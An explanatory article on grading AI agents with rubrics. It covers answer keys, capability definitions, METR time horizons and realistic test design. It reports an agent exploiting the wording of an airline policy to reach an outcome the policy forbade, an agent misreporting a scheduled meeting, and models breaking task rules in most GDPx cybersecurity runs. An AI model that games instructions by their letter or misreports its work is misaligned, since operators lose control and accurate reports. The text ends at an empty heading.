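# Rubrics for scoring what AI agents can do in realistic settings

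## Why agents' work is graded with rubrics and not answer keys

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and medical examiners use similar checklists for practical examinations. AI researchers have used rubrics to score the output of AI systems since about 2023, and the need for them grew as people gave these systems more open-ended work. A program can quickly mark thousands of multiple-choice questions against an answer key. But a market analysis or a reply to an angry customer has no single correct answer, so somebody has to decide what would make it good and then check it against those criteria.

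### The basic terms

Suppose an office is about to move, and its manager asks an AI system to read three removal firms' quotes in the office inbox, write a one-page recommendation, and add the chosen firm's site visit to the office calendar.

A *model* is a trained network that produces text and actions. Its actions are requests, such as to open an email or create a calendar entry, that the model cannot carry out itself. The *harness* is the software that executes them. It gives the model tools, instructions and memory, returns the result of each request, and repeats this loop until the model stops or its budget runs out. An *agent* is a model and a harness working together on a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic engineers, points out that any test of an agent tests both. The *configuration* is the full specification of what the testers ran: the model version,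 the harness, the tools, the instructions, the starting memory and the budget.

The *task* is the manager's request, together with the inbox and calendar as they stand at the start and the conditions for success. A *run* is one attempt at the task. Two runs can go differently even when nothing in the set-up has changed, because a model's outputs vary. The *trajectory* is the record of every step in a run, including each email the agent opened and each tool it called. The *deliverable* is the product that the agent hands over, here the one-page recommendation. (Anthropic's guide has "trial" for run and "transcript" for trajectory.)

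The state in which an agent leaves its surroundings, such as a calendar entry, can differ from what the agent reports. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), the blogger leehanchung gives the example of a calendar agent that says it has scheduled a meeting when the entry has the wrong time zone or the guests have received two invitations. A grader who reads only the agent's closing message would miss such mistakes.

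### Three ways to score a run

The oldest way to test AI is to match its output against an answer key, which is a fixed correct answer or label. If the manager had asked only which firm quoted the lowest price, a program could compare the agent's reply with a stored name. The comparison costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time.

An automatic check is looser than an answer key because a program tests only whether some condition holds after the run, however the agent brought it about. For the office move, the program could confirm that the calendar holds exactly one site visit, on a working day, with the right firm. Software tasks are well suited to this kind of check. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives an agent a reported bug from a real project and then runs the project's own test suite. A repair passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking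 the others, so two very different repairs can both pass. Automatic checks work only when somebody can write the condition as code.

Nobody can write such code for "the recommendation follows from the evidence in the quotes", because checking that takes judgment. The third method is to have a person or a model judge the work against written criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, calls such tasks "non-verifiable" because a program cannot check success exactly. A rubric for the removal memo might ask whether it gives each firm's full price including tax, whether it mentions that the cheapest quote leaves out insurance, and whether the reasons support the choice.

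Many tests combine several grading methods. Anthropic advises developers to grade with code where possible, with a model where the task needs one, and to use human graders mainly to validate the other two. Rubrics are therefore used where simpler methods fall short, which happens soon on the work that people want agents to do.

### Where the answer key breaks down

Open-ended work usually has many valid solutions. Two competent office managers might choose different removal firms, one for its price and the other for its insurance, and both be right. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. It contrasts its tasks with older test questions that have one accepted answer, such as a question about which material has certain physical properties, where the answer is gallium nitride.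 A report on how to change careers has no single correct answer. The standard for thoroughness also depends on a report's purpose, so a quick market scan should be judged differently from the checks before a company takeover.

An answer key can list every acceptable answer only when the variants are few and somebody can think of them all. Even then, matching can fail over trivial differences. This happened on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, even though its tasks had numerical answers, the kind a key should handle best. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the key held "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose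 to 95%. The new harness accounts for an unknown part of that 53-point rise.

Another option is to use only tasks that can be graded with an answer key. BrowseComp, a test of web search, does this with questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. This is a sensible design for measuring search, but it leaves out the part of a researcher's job that involves weighing the search results.

An agent's work can also be partly right. Anthropic's guide describes a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity, then fails to process the refund. This agent fails, but it does much better than one that goes wrong at the first step. With a single right-or-wrong mark, both get zero. A single mark also gives the developer little to work on, whereas separate marks for each criterion show which part failed.

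Answer keys also have no natural way to show that some errors matter more than others. A misspelled street name in the removal memo is a minor error, but a price that is wrong by a factor of ten could cost the office its budget. Sharma and colleagues therefore give each criterion a weight between −5 and +5. Negative weights penalise faults such as false statements, and the heaviest weights mark what an adequate answer must contain or avoid. They also write criteria for things the user never asked for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment, which an answer key would not naturally cover.

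### The flight that Claude Opus 4.5 was not supposed to change

The best-known example of a stored expectation going wrong comes from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents built at the company Sierra (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A second model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while using tools to act on a mock database. The airline part of the test has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Depending on the task, the scoring can check the final state of the database, what the agent told the customer, or whether the agent took certain expected actions.

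In one task, a customer wants to move a basic economy booking by two days. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, so the expected answer was a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model noticed two other rules. Customers may change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy, and may change flights on reservations in other cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then moving the flights, which would cost the customer more but comply with the wording of the policy. The test scored this as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations calls the result a better solution for the user.

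The upgrade route was better for the user, but whether it was better for the airline is less clear. Anthropic is more cautious in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) than in the launch announcement. In the system card, it says the upgrade route led to an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent, and it reports a second route in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one. Anthropic treats both as a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The behaviour stopped when testers reworded the policy to say that it was meant to rule out any path to a modification.

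On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% (a footnote in the system card gives 67.9% for Opus). After Anthropic corrected the tasks, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet scored 77.4%. The corrections covered several faults in set-up and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the change. Anthropic's own newest model gained the most from the corrections, but there is outside evidence that airline tasks of this kind needed repair. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some of the answer keys contained wrong passenger details, and others, Princeton HAL notes, contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow.

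A rubric would not by itself have fixed this task. Anthropic's system card calls the expected refusal a "grading rubric", but it worked like an answer key, and a criterion that read "the agent refuses the change" would have failed the same run. Written criteria can state the purpose behind the expected answer: the agent breaks no rule, the customer understands the extra cost, and the airline's restriction keeps its effect. Whoever writes that last criterion has to decide whether the airline's intention outweighs its wording. The original test did not settle this question, which left the gap that the model found.

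### Where rubrics come from

In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, traces the word "rubric" to the red letters (Latin *ruber*, red) with which monks opened the sections of the books they copied. Measurement specialists later used the word for the rules by which they scored students' compositions. Multiple-choice tests don't need such rules. By Popham's account, a rubric has three parts: criteria, descriptions of the levels of quality for each criterion, and a scoring strategy. The strategy may be holistic, with one overall judgment, or analytic, with a separate score for each criterion.

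In *What Is Old Is New Again*, a chapter of *Adapting VALUEs*, Grouling (2022) traces rubrics to the grading of school essays in the early 1900s. Joseph Mayer Rice sorted compositions into five piles from "Excellent" to "Failure" and boasted of scoring 60 to 70 an hour. In 1912 Milo Hillegas published a scale of sample texts against which teachers could compare their pupils' work, with Jane Austen and the Brontës near the top and invented gibberish at the bottom. Within a year the administrator Franklin Johnson objected that this was like weighing material with a yardstick, because the scale could not capture content or originality. Critics have complained ever since that rubrics measure the wrong thing consistently.

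In Grouling's view, roughly the first modern rubric came from a 1961 study funded by the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Readers had trouble agreeing on the overall quality of an essay, so Paul Diederich and two colleagues had them score ideas, form, style, mechanics and wording separately. Diederich later defended the direct testing of writing by comparing it to a swimming test, in which the examiner puts the candidate in the water. Work samples rest on the same reasoning. The candidate does part of the actual job, and the assessor then needs an agreed way to score the result.

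Marks in medicine's clinical examinations once depended heavily on the examiner and on which patient happened to be available. In 1974 John Stokes recommended checklists "to improve reliability", according to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, and a year later Ronald Harden introduced the examination named in that title. Students rotate through a series of short stations, typically 15 to 30 according to *Evolutionary trends in radiology assessment*, and an observer at a station marks each student against a checklist that the examiners agreed beforehand. The format made marking fairer, but *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the concern that a candidate can collect many small marks, miss something essential and still pass the station. The same thing can happen with any score that adds up small items, including an agent's.

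AI researchers were late to adopt rubrics for evaluation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a period up to 2023 in which developers mostly relied on overall judgments and single preference scores. These could rank two answers but gave little information about why one was better. As models took on open-ended work and began to read well enough to act as graders, researchers started to break quality into explicit criteria. Two early large examples date from 2025. HealthBench used 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 medical conversations, and PaperBench applied detailed rubrics to agents that tried to replicate published machine-learning research.

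### The four parts of a rubric-based test

Every test of this kind has a task, some evidence, a set of criteria and a grader. In the office move, the task is the manager's request with its inbox and calendar. The evidence is what the grader sees, which may be only the memo or may also include the calendar and the whole trajectory. The criteria are the things to look for and how much each one counts. The grader decides whether the work meets the criteria, and may be a removals expert, an office worker or another model.

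A weakness in one part of the grading can spoil the score even if the other parts are good. Suppose an agent is asked to write a memo and add a site visit to the calendar. An expert with excellent criteria who sees only the memo will give the same marks whether or not the agent added the visit.

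## What it means to say that an agent can do a task

A run that earns full marks on a sound rubric shows that the agent succeeded once. The office manager wants to know whether the agent can handle office moves in general, including next month's, with different firms and quotes. How to infer that from the marks depends on what "can" means.

### Performance, capability and propensity

*Performance* is what a system did in one or more runs. *Capability* is what it would do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has tested them. *Propensity* is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A rubric scores performance, and people use the scores to draw conclusions about capability and propensity.

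An agent's capability can differ from both its performance and its propensity. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but misjudges one in bad light. He performed poorly but still has the skill. Capability and propensity differed in the airline test, where Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the flight-change loophole after testers reworded the policy. The model could presumably still find such loopholes, but the new wording made it less likely to use them.

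### A conditional analysis of capability

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine-learning practitioners work with the simple idea that a model can do a task if there is some set-up in which it does the task reliably. The problem is that a model can give the right answer by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can answer correctly without adding the numbers. Memorised test data causes the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-4 had largely memorised one standard dataset of causes and effects, so a high score on it would be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

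The two philosophers therefore add a condition, adapted from an old analysis of human abilities. They say a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across many instances of the task, when it tries. Each part of this definition needs its own evidence.

Someone first has to decide what counts as doing the task, by choosing how to produce instances of it and what condition defines success. In a rubric-based test, these are the task set and the rubric. Evidence about whether they were chosen well comes from examining the test, for example by checking whether its instances resemble those the model will be given in use and whether other tests of the same ability give similar results. If a rubric rewards long memos, a high score isn't evidence that the model gives good advice.

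The background conditions include the prompt, the settings for sampling the model's output and the harness. Harding and Sharadin treat these as part of the model's surroundings, a choice they admit is largely conventional. The definition requires only that *some* suitable conditions exist, so success in one set-up can establish a capability, but a model that fails might still have succeeded in a better set-up.

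Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. This claims less about the model's mind than the word "trying" suggests. In the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when a tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but writing "plus" for "+" should not. For the removal memo, a tester could rewrite one quote so that a different firm becomes the best choice, and separately shuffle the order of the emails. Only the rewritten quote should change the recommendation.

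A model can pass this test and still get the answer wrong, so the test allows for failed attempts. It may not work for translation, where almost any change to the text matters and there may be no irrelevant change to make. Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish two procedures that always give the same output, so researchers may have to look inside the model. Long agent runs vary even when nothing in the task changes, so a tester would need several runs before and after each change to know that the change made the difference.

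Reliable success means success over a range of instances. Harding and Sharadin set no percentage for it, and the threshold depends on the capability. A single success at producing hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern. The evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs as non-attempts. A tester who could relabel failures as "not trying" after seeing them could make almost any model look capable, so the proposed procedure requires testers to decide in advance what counts as trying.

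The hardest objection concerns a model trained so thoroughly against some behaviour that it never attempts it, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin reply that the definition can be amended to require that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to success. For a model that produces text, they measure availability by the probability of the relevant outputs. This answers the objection, but it makes capability depend partly on propensity, which the original definition kept separate.

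### Luck, missing tools, refusals and repeated attempts

An agent might recommend the right removal firm only because that firm's email came first in the inbox. The run would pass a criterion that checks the firm's name. But the recommendation would change if a tester shuffled the emails, so the success is a coincidence and is no evidence that the agent can compare quotes.

Now suppose the agent writes a good memo but cannot book the site visit, because the harness has no tool to create calendar entries. The agent as configured cannot do the whole task, and the office should not buy it for that purpose. The model may still be able to, since it might only need a harness with that tool. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction for content filters. A perfect filter would block a harmful capability in deployment, but the model behind it would still have the general capability.

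An agent's success rate depends on whether refusals are counted. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent declines 40 times because the inbox contains private messages, and succeeds in 54 of the other 60. It attempts the task 60% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, but in only 54% of all runs. The 54% is the relevant figure for a manager who needs the memo by Friday, while the 90% is a better measure of whether the model has the skill, provided that the runs it declined were not the harder ones.

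On this definition, an agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts lacks the capability under those conditions, because it does not succeed reliably. But if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. If a program can identify a success, as a test suite can for a software repair, a system that makes fifty attempts and keeps the one that passes has a useful capability, at fifty times the cost. No such program exists for the removal memo, so someone would have to read fifty memos.

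### Averages, latent abilities and lists of skills

Even when the attempts and conditions are settled, the same table of results can support different claims. Suppose an agent tries ten office tasks, passes the eight that involve only email and documents, and fails the two that involve the calendar.

Most published scores measure capability as an average, which depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of a set of science questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would push its average below 40% without any change to the model.

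Item response theory, which educational testers use for standardised exams, tries to separate the system from the tasks. It gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and in its simplest form the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent with ability 1 has a 50% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1. Its chance rises to 88% on an easier task of difficulty −1 and falls to 12% on a harder task of difficulty 3. Testers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems passed which tasks. They can then compare two systems on the same scale even if the systems took partly different tests.

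The formula assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every system. One number cannot describe an agent that fails only calendar tasks if other agents find them easy. Zhou and colleagues also object that such estimates can change whenever new models are added to the pool. The numbers may also be unsuitable for comparing the sizes of advances. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as a thermometer does, so a rise from 1 to 2 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 2 to 3.

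A third theory treats capability as mastery of listed skills. On this view, the agent has mastered email and documents but not the calendar. The theory makes the most definite prediction about an eleventh task that needs the calendar, which is that the agent will fail, whereas the average would suggest an 80% chance of success. The drawback is that somebody must list the skills and decide which ones each task requires.

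### Rubrics that rate the task

Zhou and colleagues use 18 rubrics for that job. These score what a task demands, whereas the removal rubric scores a piece of work. Each covers one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding what other people believe. The levels run from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that somebody has moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

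The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five human raters. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they take the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale, plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the natural sciences scale is 4.3. Because written descriptions define the levels, repeating the hard questions in the test would not change that number.

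The resulting profile can explain failures. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts that the system will fail, because it falls short on the second scale and its surplus on the third does not make up for that. So far the method covers text questions with gradable answers, and Zhou and colleagues say that a version for agents could need more scales.

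In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, which describe the state of AI as a whole rather than individual agents. They cover nine areas, including language, social interaction and manipulation of objects. Each area has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to human ability. Such scales give policymakers a common vocabulary, but they are too coarse to predict whether a particular agent can compare three removal quotes.

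### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by the time a skilled person takes to do a task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks. METR timed engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

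METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero. With time in minutes and invented values of a = 3 and b = 0.5, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed on 73% of tasks that take a person 16 minutes and 27% of tasks that take a little over four hours.

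GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizons doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year (METR, 2026). Since then, they have doubled about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

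The 27 hours are human time, and an agent may need much less. Much of the 50% comes from mixing tasks that a model nearly always passes with tasks that it nearly always fails, so a second try at a failed task does not necessarily have an even chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard curve, with independent runs, would predict about 60%.

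The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons also depend on which tasks are used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours on its tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR, using different tasks, estimated 12 hours for the same model, with an interval from 5 to 66.

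Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 2- to 30-minute tasks are all about equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### When longer work is not harder work

The curve gives a horizon only if success falls as tasks get longer, as it does on METR's software tasks. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported no such fall on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8%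 of them. When the testers grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. In the formula, b is then zero or negative, so there is no meaningful horizon.

The Center's examples suggest why. A skilled person can sometimes transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, though current models can't do either. Models can also finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Human time indicates difficulty well only when the tasks are similar enough in other respects. Mixing many kinds of work could also hide a decline within each kind.

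OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The kind of work made a larger difference than the length of the task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

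For its update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, a task without checkable answers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 27-hour horizon is therefore strong evidence that a model can do long software tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that it can do a day's work that depends on judgment, even within AI research.

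### Elicitation

All these figures depend on *elicitation*, testers' efforts to get a system's best performance. Different methods affect different parts of the conditional analysis. Showing a model a few worked examples can clarify which task to attempt, so it tries more often. Harding and Sharadin suggest that asking it to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success when it tries. A little further training can also bring out an ability the model already had, though strictly speaking this produces a new model.

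The Remote Labor Index shows how much a serious attempt involves. The testers ran each model in the strongest commercial harness for its family, on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center reports that this review loop improved results.

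Better elicitation makes a test a fairer measure of what a model can do, but it complicates comparisons over time. The previous best published result on the index was 4.17%, from an older model in a different harness, so the rise to 15.8% reflects both better models and better elicitation, in unknown proportions. Unequal budgets similarly complicate comparisons between models. The testers allowed most models $50 per project and Fable 5 $150, because its higher prices would otherwise have cut many projects short. Harding and Sharadin would defend giving each model the conditions that suit it, since identical conditions can hold back one model more than another. A buyer with $50 to spend per project would still want Fable 5's result on that budget.

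Weak elicitation matters most when the conclusion is that a system *cannot* do something. If an agent given a poor prompt and a ten-minute limit fails to compare the quotes, the manager has learned that this configuration is not good enough. A safety tester who concluded from a similar failure that a model lacked a dangerous capability would take a much larger risk, because a determined user might spend weeks finding a better set-up.

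## What makes a test setting realistic

A task that leaves out the awkward parts of the job is unrealistic, even if the agent has a strong harness and a generous budget. The office manager's real inbox might hold forty messages from removal firms, including an old quote and a later correction, and only a colleague in finance might know the budget for the move. If a tester gives the agent three clean quotes and a budget figure, the task is easier and the agent will probably score higher on the same rubric.

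"Realistic" is too vague to check, so it helps to break it into features that a designer can set and report separately. These include where the task came from, whether its context is in the prompt or somewhere in the files, and whether the information is contradictory or incomplete. They also include the agent's tools, its limits on time and money, whether it can consult anyone, and whether it can damage anything. Making these features more lifelike usually makes a score a better guide to real use, but it often makes the work harder to grade.

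### Where the task comes from

Real work contains demands that a test designer would not think of, but it can be harder to grade than an invented task, which can be given a clear condition for success. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare several tests and give the Remote Labor Index an edge in realism because its tasks are projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. Professionals devised the tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the developers then used language models to make them harder. It is unclear how far this took the tasks away from ordinary work. Designers also have to select among real projects. The Remote Labor Index takes only those that a grader can judge by looking or listening, so it consists mostly of multimedia work.

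Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 industry experts, has a stricter rule for accepting tasks. Experts submit past projects that took them days or weeks, with the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to score it. Reviewers accept a project only if a program can check the output or a clear rubric can base the judgment on something observable. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept rebuilding an existing game in a named program, because code can feed the same moves to both versions and compare the maps, characters and events.

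Code can therefore do most of the grading. When a model has to look at a video or a rendered scene, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code combines the answers. The drawback is that the rule allows only tasks that copy an existing game, which is a different job from inventing one.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirements of seven companies that use AI agents in their core business into 94 tasks, and keeps much of the original vagueness. The tasks therefore include demands that an outsider would probably not have invented, but the test builders must work out with each company what counts as a good result. This can take a lot of work, since about a quarter of the 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed had no explicit evaluation criteria. Experts' standards also change over time, so a rubric may need revising within months.

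Rebuilding requests that people really made comes closest to everyday use. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,000 anonymised records of people using coding agents in June and July 2026. Its 129 tasks have a mix of activities similar to that in the records, whereas the SWE-bench tests concentrate on fixing bugs. A record contains only what the original agent saw, so the user's other files are missing. Recovery agents restore the files that appear in the record and fill the gaps by inference or from public sources.

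To test a reconstruction, Shi and colleagues replay the recorded tool calls in order, and a model scores from 0 to 1 how closely each result matches the original. The average score across all compared calls was 0.92, and reviewers accepted 83% of the rebuilt file collections. This is good evidence that the original agent would have met nearly the same conditions, but weaker evidence about a new agent that opens a different folder, whose contents may be guesswork. These tasks also have no reference solution, so they rely on a model grader with an 11-part rubric.

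Designers also choose which occupations to sample. Sun and colleagues cover 55 subfields derived from the US government's classification of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call this kind of sampling a mistake. Their paper, *GDPx*, launched a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay off most, so they cover eleven domains, including chip design, law and trading, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. That is a reasonable way to follow the most profitable uses, but an insurer could learn little from a high score.

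### Supplied context and context the agent must find

Many tests give the agent everything it needs in the prompt and a few attachments. Office workers usually have to find the information themselves, and AA-Briefcase tries to reproduce that. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four simulated multi-week projects, which cover data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including email and chat exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 messages. For each task, the agent must work across hundreds of files to produce something like a financial model or a board presentation.

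The testers identified the smallest set of files an agent must read to meet each criterion. The stronger models, those that met at least 30% of the criteria overall, met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The drop was steeper for weaker models.

A test that supplies all the context would therefore probably overstate how well these models do in a messy office. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because a check that draws on five files may also need harder reasoning. To isolate the effect of searching, a tester could set the same task twice, once with the relevant files already picked out.

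Hidden context can still be easy to grade. If the designers planted a corrected price in one email, a grader can easily check whether the agent used it. Grading is harder when the agent has searched 2,000 files, because it may have found a good reason for an answer that the rubric's writer never considered, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the airline policy. Someone has to know the whole collection well enough to recognise such a case.

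GDPx has a similar design. According to Under30CEO, its finance tasks are set in a mock private-equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance. A zero doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the facts or misused them, so a test this hard needs separate criteria for finding facts and for using them.

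### Contradictory and missing information

AA-Briefcase's sources sometimes contradict each other, and APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. Brand and Burnham say they cannot judge how realistic this kind of constructed messiness is. They also point out that developers remove private and commercially sensitive details from test data, which may make it simpler than the original.

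Suppose two emails from one removal firm give different prices. If the second says it replaces the first, a criterion can name the one correct figure. If nothing in the inbox shows which price is correct, a good memo might use the higher price, give both, or recommend a phone call. A criterion that requires one figure would then fail good work. The rubric should instead reward how the agent handles the conflict, for example with "tells the manager that the firm gave two different prices".

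Lu and colleagues note that companies' requests often contain constraints that outsiders cannot see. An agent with no way of discovering such a constraint can meet it only by luck, so missing it doesn't show a lack of skill. A hidden requirement is fair if it appears somewhere in the task material or if any competent professional would know it.

Requirements scattered across files matter more as models improve. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models mostly failed AA-Briefcase tasks by missing relevant files or producing something unusable. More capable models more often produced a usable deliverable that left out some requirements, including scattered ones.

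### Tools, software and the web

Each agent in Agents' Last Exam works on a virtual computer with the professional software already installed. Graphical programs are the intended main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents rarely used them and often wrote scripts instead. The method is irrelevant if a client needs only a finished image, but an architect may need a model that colleagues can edit in their usual program. If the job has such a requirement, the rubric has to include it.

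Unsuitable software can also limit an agent in ways a customer would never encounter. One early set-up for the Remote Labor Index used a Linux virtual desktop. Photoshop and Fusion 360 are not available for Linux, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Another set-up steered models towards a video generator that was bad at rendering text, and their videos had the same fault. The testers have since improved the software, as the previous section described.

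Live web access is normal in office work, but it makes a test harder to repeat. Websites disappear, and events that a task asks an agent to predict eventually happen. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, a test of office work, are set at a time that has already passed, so an agent may be able to look up what it was supposed to predict. APEX-Agents avoids this by blocking the web, which keeps its answers stable but removes a tool that any consultant would use.

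### Time and money

Agents' Last Exam stops a run after five hours, and only 3.8% of runs reach that limit. GDPx allows eight hours by default. AA-Briefcase instead allows 500 turns (rounds of model output) and lets the agent submit or give up at any point. Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 24 minutes per task.

These limits are generous, so cost is often the more realistic constraint. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 4 cents, though none of the cheapest models came near the top scores. On GDPx, the relative price difference was smaller, and the more expensive model scored only slightly higher. According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12% at $51.41 per task, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% at $16.29.

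Long runs are expensive, so testers can afford fewer repeats and learn less about how much the score varies. If a time limit cuts a run short, the grader receives an unfinished file that looks like incompetent work. Testers should report such runs separately, because a customer could often fix the problem by allowing another hour.

### Someone to ask and something to lose

The three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed all give the agent one fixed prompt and no further input until it submits its result. Trace2Eval similarly reduces each recorded conversation to a single request. People at work ask what the client meant, show a draft and change direction. A test that gives the agent no one to consult cannot measure whether it asks the right question, and may penalise a sensible agent that would have asked.

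A model can play the person the agent talks to, as in τ²-bench, but this adds a second source of variation to the scores. In a test about an office move, a simulated colleague may volunteer the budget in one run and withhold it in the next, so that two equally good agents get different marks. The designer can limit this by specifying what the colleague knows and when to reveal it. The rubric could then award marks for finding out the budget before making a recommendation. It would also need a penalty for unnecessary questions, or an agent could earn marks by asking about everything.

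Mistakes in a test usually have no real consequences. If an agent books the wrong removal firm, the error affects only a mock calendar, which the testers reset before the next run. Designers can still count mistakes in the score. For example, AutomationBench-AA, listed on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, uses simulated business software and scores the share of objectives that an agent completes without violating a guardrail.

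In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity runs, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Tamindir's Turkish report on the launch.

A program can detect a forbidden action if the designer has defined it precisely. Deciding how much credit for useful work a violation should cancel is harder. A short test also cannot capture damage that shows up later, such as a client quietly leaving.

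### Current results

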